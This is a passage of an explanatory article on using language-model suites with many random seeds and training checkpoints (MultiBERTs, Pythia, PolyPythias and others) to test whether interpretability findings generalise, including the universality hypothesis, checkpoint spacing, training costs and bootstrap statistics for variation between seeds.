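# Model suites with multiple random seeds and training checkpoints as tools for interpretability

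## Seeds, checkpoints and why one trained model is not enough

A model suite is a set of neural networks that a research group trains with one documented recipe and releases together, so that the models differ in only a few known ways. Most suites consist of language models, which learn to predict text. Some groups train the same model several times from different random starting points, set by seeds. Others save copies of one model, called checkpoints, at many points during training, or build the same design at several sizes. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use the suites to check whether something they found in one model also appears in the others, and when in training it appeared.

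Studying one trained model cannot show whether a unit in it results from the training recipe or from chance in that run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined retrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found a unit that becomes active almost exactly when the preceding piece of text contains a comma. Such a unit might form in any network with the same design and training text, or a second run might handle commas differently. When the researchers compared the model with four others trained the same way, they found close counterparts of the comma detector, but most units in these models had none.

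### Artifact and procedure

The usual terms for this problem come from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021). An artifact is one particular trained model. The procedure is everything that went into making it: the architecture, the training data, the method for choosing starting weights, and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Because training involves chance, one procedure can produce many different artifacts.

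Sellam and colleagues studied BERT, a Google language model. Thousands of papers had already reported on its performance, most of them using the same few released models because training a new one takes so much computing. A single run took Sellam and colleagues about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Sharing models saves computing and makes studies easy to compare, but it leaves unclear how much of the reported results is due to BERT's design and how much to chance in a particular training run.

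Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 more times and compared the results with the original. On most language tasks, the original scored within the range of the new runs. But it beat all 25 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse than the new runs on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Someone who had only the original would have misjudged how well models trained this way usually do on those two tests. The new runs also differed from the original in some training details, and Sellam and colleagues think both chance and those details may have contributed to the gaps.

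Studying one trained model is enough when the question is about that model, as when someone audits a model already in use. But Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that interpretability researchers usually want to make general claims, and do so after examining only one or a few models. They seldom say which population of models their sample is meant to represent, and the field has no agreed way to decide.

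### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, a GPT-type model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

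Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in each layer, move information between tokens. For the current token, a head assigns attention weights that sum to one across that token and the ones before it, then copies a transformed version of the information there into the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head attends and what it copies are separable calculations with separate weights. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, so a researcher can study or remove one head while leaving the rest in place.

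The other part is the feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Its hidden layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector *x* by a set of input weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a non-linear function σ, which gives its activation:

activation = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The neuron then adds a second set of weights, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on later layers and on the prediction. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 such neurons.

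### Features, circuits and ablation

Many neurons represent more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore often work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons or of many entries in the residual stream, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a broader definition that also includes curved and other structures, and it requires that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Most methods still look for directions.

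A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard example involves the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses those marks to find "sat", the word that followed the previous "cat", attends to it, and raises the probability that it comes next. Olsson and colleagues test for such heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. These contain no familiar phrases, so a head that continues the repetition must be copying from the earlier occurrence rather than relying on memorised word pairs.

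Seeing a head behave like this does not prove that the model depends on it. The usual check is ablation, in which the researcher removes or overwrites a component's output and measures what changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is the model's ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning.

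### What a seed fixes and what a checkpoint saves

Computers generate random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from one number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same draws. In training a language model, the seed usually determines the starting weights, which in the MultiBERTs come from a narrow bell curve around zero, and the order in which the model sees its training text. Changing the seed changes both, while the architecture, the body of text and the training settings stay the same. When two runs differ in both starting weights and data order, an analyst can't tell from comparing them which of the two caused a given difference.

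A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can load a checkpoint and run, probe or ablate it as they would a finished model. Pythia, a suite often used in this work, includes 154 checkpoints for each model.

A suite with several seeds, checkpoints and model sizes lets researchers compare models across each of the three. Comparing across seeds holds everything constant except chance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data will end up with the same attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest possible change to a model. If that is right, the similarity between seeds is a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after any larger change, such as a new architecture or different training text.

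Comparing a model's checkpoints shows when a mechanism forms and what else changes then. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of checkpoints of each of their models and found that induction heads form in a short window early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply.

Comparing models of different sizes can show whether a mechanism in a small model also appears in a large one. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on the same text in the same order to minimize other differences. But the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, is still about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the numbers of layers and attention heads also vary.

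Comparing both checkpoints and seeds is more useful than comparing either alone. Checkpoints from one run can show when an attention head appears, but only other seeds can show whether that timing is typical. Trott tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using 16 checkpoints per run and nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared at much the same time across seeds and model sizes, after roughly a thousand training steps, but the layer in which they appeared was less consistent. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) similarly tracked neurons through the training of five GPT-2 runs.

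Researchers in these studies cannot look up the same component in two runs by its number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Two neurons in a layer can be swapped, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. Trott similarly notes that nothing in training favours head 1 of layer 3 for a given job over the other attention heads in that layer. The coordinates of the residual stream are even more arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that the entire stream could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. To compare two seeds, a researcher therefore has to decide what counts as a match, then search the second run for the component that best matches one in the first.

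### The universality hypothesis

These comparisons test the universality hypothesis, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues proposed it while working with image-recognition networks. In four different architectures, they had found neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal.

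Two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated even if they detect different things. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same pictures. A researcher therefore has to characterise both neurons before calling them the same.

"The same" can itself mean several things. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which models may agree:

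- Functional universality concerns inputs and outputs. Two networks agree at this level if, for instance, they make the same next-token predictions.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps of the computation, such as whether transformers that learn to sort strings always arrive at the same sorting method.
- Representational universality concerns the information that the activations contain, for example whether every network keeps track of a token's position in the text.
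- Implementation universality concerns individual parts: whether single neurons or heads in different models specialise in the same job, as induction heads appear to.

Agreement at any of these levels is a matter of degree, and agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which studied small networks trained on group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, represents these elements as matrices, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Chughtai and colleagues worked out an algorithm based on this idea, then examined the trained networks' internals and found that the networks consistently used it.

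Most groups can be written as matrices in more than one way, however, so the algorithm has a family of versions. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family, but which circuits a given network learned from it, and in what order, was arbitrary. Whether the networks had learned the same thing therefore depended on whether one compared their general algorithm or their individual circuits, and the researchers called the evidence for universality mixed.

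Even at one level of analysis, whether two models match can depend on the matching rule. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features but in different directions, so the features match once the researcher rotates one model's activations onto the other's. Its data come from a toy transformer and one of the smallest Pythia models, so for now this is a proposal about small networks.

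Barez and colleagues reduce the levels to two. Weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality means that their internal representations converge as well. They judge that attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support the weak form. The strong form has less support because the evidence for it relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

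How researchers should spend their effort depends on how far universality holds. If it held in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could compile a sort of periodic table of features to consult for each new model, and months of manual work on one network would apply to all its successors. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues add that in this second case it makes little sense to trace circuits by hand, and effort would be better spent on automated methods that can start afresh with each model. They also use partial universality as a search method, reasoning that whatever recurs across models is more likely to be fundamental and should be studied first.

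Bali and colleagues see this as a concern for both safety and science. They give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit inside it might seem to explain the disease, but unless the same circuit forms in several retrained copies, it may reflect only that run's random starting point. Barez and colleagues warn that if only the weak form of universality holds, even a complete account of how one model works may fail to generalise to others.

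## Choosing a suite

Training several copies of a language model is expensive, so it usually makes sense to start with a public suite. The oldest in common use is the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT trained by Sellam and colleagues. In 2021 Stanford CRFM, a university centre for research on large AI models, retrained two sizes of GPT-2 five times each in a project called Mistral, which is unrelated to the company of that name. Pythia, from the open research group EleutherAI, originally had one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five small sizes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) varied the training text as well as the seed and the size.

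| Suite | Released by | Design and sizes | Seeds per size | Checkpoints per run | Training text | What a new seed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Sellam and colleagues | BERT-Base, one size | 25 | 28 extra for 5 runs; final model only for the other 20 | English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus | Starting weights and data order |
| Stanford GPT-2 | Stanford CRFM | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 5 | 610 | OpenWebText | "Random seed", with no further detail |
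| Pythia | Biderman and colleagues | GPT-type, 8 sizes from 70M to 12B | 1 | 154 | The Pile, plus a second set of models on a deduplicated Pile | One seed only |
| PolyPythias | van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia design, 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 9 new, plus the original | 154 | The Pile | Starting weights and batch composition; six extra 160M runs change only one |
| DataDecide | Magnusson and colleagues | GPT-type, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B | 3, all complete only at 1B | About 29 on average | 25 different recipes | Starting weights and data order |

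None of these suites includes multiple seeds for a model larger than one billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, using the design of Meta's Llama 2 and 210 billion tokens of text for each. They analysed 21 checkpoints, but van der Wal and colleagues note that outside researchers cannot download them. Researchers who need training histories at that scale can use OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models, which has many checkpoints at 7 billion parameters and above.

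### Which questions each suite can answer

The MultiBERTs have the most seeds, which helps in estimating how often a component recurs across runs. If a component forms in a fraction *p* of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in all *n* runs examined is *p*ⁿ. With five runs, that chance is still 5% when *p* is only 0.55, so five out of five is weak evidence that the component nearly always forms. By the same 5% threshold, ten out of ten makes values of *p* below about 0.74 unlikely, and 25 out of 25 raises the limit to about 0.89.

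Unlike GPT, BERT reads a passage in both directions and learns by filling in hidden tokens, up to 80 in each 512-token sequence in the MultiBERTs. Results about heads that help a model predict the next token may therefore not carry over to BERT. Only five of the 25 MultiBERTs runs have checkpoints from earlier in training, so a study of when something forms is limited to five seeds.

The Stanford GPT-2 models have fewer seeds but by far the most checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues searched them for recurring neurons. The full set is 22 terabytes, and Stanford CRFM at first put only a small part of it online and offered to mail the rest on external drives. Its *Download Models* page now lists all ten runs, with instructions for downloading individual checkpoints.

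These models differ from OpenAI's GPT-2 in how they calculate attention. Training runs crashed when some numbers in that calculation grew too large for their 16-bit format, so Stanford CRFM did the calculation in 32 bits and scaled it down according to the layer's depth. All the released runs finished, but the developers warned that some might still have "structural flaws", because a numerical setting had fallen lower in those runs than in others. They also released the training logs, including those of failed runs. If one of the five seeds lacks a component, it is worth checking its log before attributing the difference to chance.

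Pythia is best for questions about model size and about particular training text. Biderman and colleagues released software that reconstructs every batch, so a researcher can find out exactly what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. They used this to test whether the 12-billion-parameter model was more likely to memorise text from late in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 correctly. The memorised sequences were spread evenly through training, so order made little difference.

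Because the data order is known, researchers can also make controlled changes to the text. Biderman and colleagues retrained four models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four then made fewer stereotyped choices on a test that links pronouns to occupations. The original and altered versions of each model were identical up to that checkpoint, so the pronouns are the likely cause. However, the experiment used only one seed per size, so it does not establish whether a model with other starting weights would have changed as much.

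PolyPythias trains five model sizes with multiple seeds and keeps Pythia's full checkpoint schedule. It is the natural choice for testing whether something forms at the same point in training across runs, as Trott did for previous-token heads. Most of its runs train smoothly, with two exceptions at 410M.

DataDecide is the only one of the five suites with many different training datasets. Magnusson and colleagues built it to find out whether developers can choose data for a large model by testing small ones. They trained models on 25 data recipes. Some were well-known collections of text, and others were variants with one part removed or a stricter quality filter. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better model at 1 billion parameters. Comparing models with 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe in about 80% of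 pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

Magnusson and colleagues averaged three full 1B runs per recipe to determine which recipe was best. For some recipes, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between seeds, so a comparison based on single runs could easily pick the wrong recipe. Interpretability researchers can use the same runs to test whether a feature depends on the training data. The suite is less useful for comparing fully trained seeds below 1B, where the second and third runs stop after 25% of the target compute budget, leaving one complete model per recipe and size.

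DataDecide and Pythia also differ in how much data they use for each model size. Every DataDecide model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models train on more text. Every Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model in the original suite and 25 for the largest. Two Pythia models of different sizes at the same step have therefore trained on the same text, but the smaller one has trained on more tokens per parameter.

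### Starting weights and data order

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing ordinary runs cannot show which of the two caused the same kind of attention head to form in layer 3 of one run and layer 5 of another. Adding more ordinary seeds improves the estimate of the total variation but does not separate the two causes.

In PolyPythias, "data order" is too narrow a term for how the training data varies between seeds. Training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the software behind Pythia shuffles the documents before this packing step, so a new seed puts different documents next to each other and makes the cuts in different places. They prefer the term "batch composition" because most sequences in one run have no exact counterpart in another.

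In studies of memorisation and of context, a researcher can't assume that a training sequence from one run also appeared in another, since the second run may have split the same document in two or placed it after a different neighbour. The second run may also have left out some of the text altogether. The Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer and a run uses about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth goes unused, and a new shuffle can leave out a different tenth.

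EleutherAI has released six further 160M-parameter runs that separate the effects of data order and starting weights. Its *PolyPythias* collection lists three runs labelled "data-seed", which differ from the original only in data order, and three labelled "weight-seed", which differ only in starting weights. Including the original, this gives four runs for comparing data orders and four for comparing starting weights.

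The data-seed runs also start from identical weights, so their attention heads can be matched by number, unlike those in runs with ordinary seeds. Head 1 of layer 3, for example, starts out the same in two such runs, and a researcher can follow it through training in both to see whether it ends up doing the same job.

The six runs cover only one model size, and each changes one thing from the same original model. On their own, they cannot show whether the effect of data order depends on the starting weights. The ordinary seeds might fill that gap. If "data-seed1" and "weight-seed1" use the same data order and starting weights, respectively, as the ordinary "seed1" run, then those three runs and the original make a complete two-by-two comparison. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* page does not settle whether they do, but it lists a checkpoint at step 0, before training begins. Comparing the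 step 0 weights of "weight-seed1" and "seed1" would show whether their starting weights match, but the data order would need a separate check.

### How much training passes between checkpoints

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Biderman and colleagues saved the model before training, at step 1 and each doubling up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 covers about one billion tokens, and every later gap covers about 2.1 billion.

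Evenly spaced checkpoints are coarser early in training, relative to how much text the model has read. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 that amount doubles, while the last gap adds less than 1%. Many of the changes worth studying also happen in the early gaps. Van der Wal and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that various circuits emerge in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, or roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000. Only five of the 154 checkpoints fall in that range.

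With checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, an ability that disappeared at step 2,200 and came back by step 2,900 would leave no trace in the saved models. If two heads both form between steps 1,000 and 2,000, researchers cannot tell from the checkpoints which came first, so they cannot tell whether one depended on the other. They can also miss differences between seeds. If a head forms at step 1,100 in one run and step 1,900 in another, it is missing from both at step 1,000 and present in both at step 2,000, so the runs seem to agree on timing even though the head took over 70% longer to form in the second.

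The MultiBERTs checkpoints are even further apart. Each training step covers 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens. For five of the runs, Sellam and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps (2.6 billion tokens) up to step 200,000, and every 100,000 steps (13 billion tokens) after that. The Stanford models average one checkpoint every 656 steps over a 400,000-step run.

Researchers can narrow the gaps between checkpoints by training a new run and saving it more often. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, a 160M model with a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. At Pythia's batch size, 50 steps are about 105 million tokens, a twentieth of Pythia's usual gap.

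However, checkpoints from a new run do not replace the ones missing from the old run, because early in training the same step number can correspond to different stages of learning in the two models. The new model's loss on held-out text differed from that of EleutherAI's deduplicated 160M model by 0.287 at step 1,000, and by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. The new checkpoints can show the order of events inside one network, but since there is only one such run, other seeds would be needed to tell whether that order is typical.

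### What the runs cost

The gaps in these suites are mostly due to cost. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million US dollars, called this "ruinously expensive" and trained one copy of each model instead. Training one model of every size takes 136,070 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, including 72,300 for the 12B model. Twenty-five seeds would take about 3.4 million hours, so the estimate implies a price of a little under three dollars an hour. The paper's models actually cost four times as much as a single set, because the team trained on two versions of the Pile and then retrained everything to correct inconsistencies.

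Small models take much less compute to train. A 70M run takes 510 hours, a 160M run 1,030 and a 410M run 2,540. At those rates, the nine new PolyPythias seeds at these three sizes would take about 36,700 hours, roughly half the time of a single 12B run. Van der Wal and colleagues say they chose more seeds and checkpoints over larger models because they had limited computing power. All 25 MultiBERTs together took about 43,200 chip-hours on Google's hardware.

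A researcher who needs something the suites lack can sometimes train new models, especially if the question concerns early training. Training a 160M-parameter model to step 3,000 would take about 22 A100-hours at Pythia's speed, so ten new seeds with frequent checkpoints would take about 220. The learning rate should follow the schedule for a full-length run, or the early steps will not be comparable to those of a full run.

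### Checking which model a name refers to

In March 2023, Biderman and colleagues replaced their preliminary Pythia suite, and some of the new models have the same names as the old ones. The earlier 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about four million tokens, so one of their training steps covers a different amount of text than a step in the current versions. The suite's model names had also changed that January, when 350M became 410M.

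A correction to Pythia's 14M and 31M models affects comparisons between seeds. EleutherAI trained these models after the original suite because interpretability researchers wanted smaller ones. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M* pages, the models posted there until 27 February 2026 had been trained on the deduplicated Pile, not the standard one. The nine extra seeds at each size used the standard Pile. Anyone who downloaded a model from either page before that date and compared it with the extra seeds was therefore changing the training data as well as the seed.

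The published PolyPythias results may have this problem too. A third-party note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, identifies the model versions behind the archived test results for the original 14M and 31M runs, and both now belong to the deduplicated models. The note wrongly claims that the public runs cannot separate starting weights from data order, but it gives the exact file versions, so its identification of the models is easy to check. EleutherAI's collection also lists the deduplicated models next to the new seeds at these two sizes. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is safer to use seeds 1 to 9, or to download the corrected original and record its exact version.

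### Two worked choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the starting weights or the order of the training data determines which layer an induction head forms in. Pythia has too few seeds, and ordinary seeds in any suite change both at once. PolyPythias has six 160M runs that separate them, three that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. The researcher would find the induction heads in the final checkpoint of the original model and of each of these runs. If the heads stay in the same layers when only the data order changes, but move when only the starting weights change, the starting weights are the more likely cause.

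The spacing of checkpoints doesn't matter here, since the question is about where the heads end up. It would matter if the researcher also wanted to know which runs form them first, because the released checkpoints are too far apart to show differences of a few hundred steps. In that case it would be worth training a few short runs with more frequent saves. Three runs of each kind are too few to estimate how often the layer changes, so the nine ordinary 160M seeds would still be useful for measuring the total variation.

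Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a neuron that tracks closing brackets forms only in models trained on computer code. More seeds trained on the Pile would not help, because they all use the same kinds of text. DataDecide includes models trained on Dolma 1.7, a large mixed collection, and others trained on the same collection without code. It has three complete runs of each at 1B parameters, so the researcher can search six finished models for the neuron.

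The best possible result would be a neuron that appears in all three models trained on code and in none of the three trained without it. If the recipe made no difference and exactly three of the six models had the neuron, this result would still occur one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to pick three models from six. Any less clean split would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between seeds. Both sets of models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained without code saw more of everything else. A neuron could therefore be missing because of the data that replaced the code, and the recipes that leave out Reddit or other sources would help to check for that.

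## Measuring variation between seeds and spotting unusual runs

Before comparing the internals of several runs, a researcher needs to know how much the runs' behavior differs. Scores and predictions are easier to compare than neurons or attention heads, and they can reveal an unusual run before anyone spends months analyzing it.

### What a handful of seeds can show

Suppose a training recipe produces a certain kind of attention head in 20% of runs. Each run then has an 80% chance of lacking it, so five runs will all lack it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

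| Runs examined | Chance that all of them lack a structure that forms in 20% of runs | Upper limit on a structure's frequency if no run has it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 11% |

The limits in the last column are one-sided 95% bounds. Subtracting them from 100% gives the lower limits of 55%, 74% and 89% for a structure that every run has. A structure found in none of five runs could therefore still form in nearly half of all runs. Mixed results leave even more uncertainty. If three of five runs have the structure, the usual exact 95% interval for its frequency is 15% to 95%. With 15 of 25, it narrows to 39% to 79%.

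Measurements on a continuous scale have the same problem. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between seeds can plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured in five runs. With 25 runs, the range is 0.8 to 1.4.

Comparing two training methods takes more runs than many studies have. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two such methods with three seeds each. On every measure, all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, but the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the results, gave a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That is the lowest p-value possible with three runs per group, because the six ranks can be divided between the groups in only 20 ways, and two of those separate the groups completely, one in each direction. With four runs per group the lowest possible p-value is 0.03, and with five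 it is 0.008.

Small samples matter most when the effect is no larger than the variation between seeds. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 154 million parameters on an artificial language, such as one made of nested brackets, and then on a natural language. It ran each setup three times. In some setups, training on the artificial language first helped in one run and hurt in another, so a study with one run could have reported either result.

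Larger models also vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable. Two runs can therefore have similar perplexity, the measure that training improves, and still differ in what they can do.

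### The Multi-Bootstrap

A score from a suite is uncertain because the suite contains only a few of the runs that the training recipe could have produced, and the test contains only a few of the possible questions. Sellam and colleagues designed a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for both.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. The draws are "with replacement", so one item can come up several times and another not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for seeds and test items separately:

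1. Put the results in a grid, with a column for each seed and a row for each test item.
2. Draw as many seeds as the suite contains, with replacement.
3. Draw as many test items as the test contains, also with replacement.
4. Score each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average the scores.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions) and measure how much the averages vary.

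Here is a small example, in which 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 7 out of 12, or 0.58. Suppose the first draw gives runs A, A and C and questions 1, 2, 2 and 4. Each drawn run gets three of these four right, so the average is 0.75. If the second draw gives runs B, B and C and questions 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 0.25. Over all possible draws, the standard deviation of the average is 0.21. If we drew only the runs and kept the four questions fixed, the standard deviation would be 0.07, which would make the score look three times as precise as it is.

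Sellam and colleagues distinguish two designs for measuring the effect of a change to the model. In a paired design, the researcher applies the change to each existing run, for example by removing an attention head or training a little longer. Each seed then has a "before" and an "after" version, and every repetition draws one sample of seeds and test items and uses it for both. An unpaired design compares separately trained sets of models, so every repetition draws seeds independently for each set and uses the same test items for both.

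Pairing can make a large difference. Suppose three runs have bias scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and some treatment lowers them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Ignoring the test items, the drop in a paired analysis is exactly 0.10 in every repetition, whichever seeds are drawn. If the same six numbers came from six unrelated runs, the average drop would still be 0.10, but its standard deviation would be 0.13, and the treated group would have the higher score in 23% of repetitions. The p-value in this method is the share of repetitions where the difference has the wrong sign, so here it would be 0.23.

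Sometimes one side of the comparison has only one model, as with the original BERT. Sellam and colleagues then resample only the new runs and compare them with the original's single score. On SQuAD 2.0, the original scored 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points lower than the new runs (95% interval). The interval doesn't measure how much the original recipe's results would vary if Google ran it again.

The method works for interpretability measurements as well as test scores. The rows of the grid can be prompts, and each entry can be the change in a prediction when the researcher ablates a component. However, the mathematical guarantee holds only for large numbers of both seeds and items. With few seeds, a bootstrap underestimates the variation between them, by about 18% for three seeds, 11% for five and 2% for 25. It also can't draw a kind of run that the suite doesn't contain, so if all five seeds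 in a suite lack a head that forms in 20% of runs, every repetition will lack it too.

### Gender bias in the MultiBERTs

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on Winogender, a test of gender bias that uses sentences about 60 occupations and checks which person a model matches to a pronoun. The bias score is the correlation between the model's tendency to link each occupation with men or women and the actual shares of men and women in that occupation in the US. A score of zero means that the model's choices do not follow those shares.

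The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who downloaded a single model could have concluded that BERT has almost no such bias or a lot of it.

Part of this range came from the measurement. To answer the questions, each BERT model needs a small additional network, which has its own random seed. Sellam and colleagues trained five of these networks per model and averaged their scores. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 between BERT models. When the researchers instead averaged groups of five scores drawn regardless of model, the standard deviation was 0.05, so most of the variation came from the BERT models. They then trained 25 more networks for each of several models. The BERT model with seed 0 averaged 0.37 and the one with seed 1 averaged 0.57 (p = 0.009).

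The treatment was to train each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns, which makes this a paired design. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a drop of 0.162 (p = 0.001), with no significant change in accuracy. Seeds 0 and 1 differed by 0.203 before any treatment, so a researcher who compared an untreated model with a treated model from another seed could easily have missed the effect or exaggerated it.

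Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning, to see if this worked better than adding it at the end. These had no matching partners, so the analysis was unpaired:

| What the bootstrap redraws | Difference in bias score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The first row is strong evidence that full retraining reduces bias further, but only for these 60 occupations. The result is no longer significant once the analysis allows for a different choice of occupations. An interpretability study that tests a circuit on 25 seeds but only a few dozen prompts has the same weakness.

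The theorem behind the method covers only scores that are averages over test items, so it does not cover correlations. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other measures, but they have not proved this.

### How far sister runs agree

Two runs can have the same score while getting different questions right. To measure this in PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of each run with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

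κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Kappa is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for two models guessing evenly among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions.

Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. At the peak, the models were only just beginning to do better than chance, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all favoured the same wrong answers, so the high agreement doesn't mean that they had learned the same things. The later value is more informative because it shows that the models still disagreed on many individual questions, even though average accuracy was similar across seeds.

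In the MultiBERTs, the seed matters more when the test sentences differ from the training examples. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, models from different seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time. On a set of sentences written to break the patterns common in the training examples, agreement fell to 81.9%, and accuracy varied by almost 20 percentage points between seeds. When the same pretrained BERT model was fine-tuned with different seeds, the resulting models agreed on 88.3% of these harder sentences, so some of the disagreement would remain even with identical pretraining.

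Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because they depend only on which option ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that models give to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives token *s* the probability *p*(*s*) and the other gives it *q*(*s*), then

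KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

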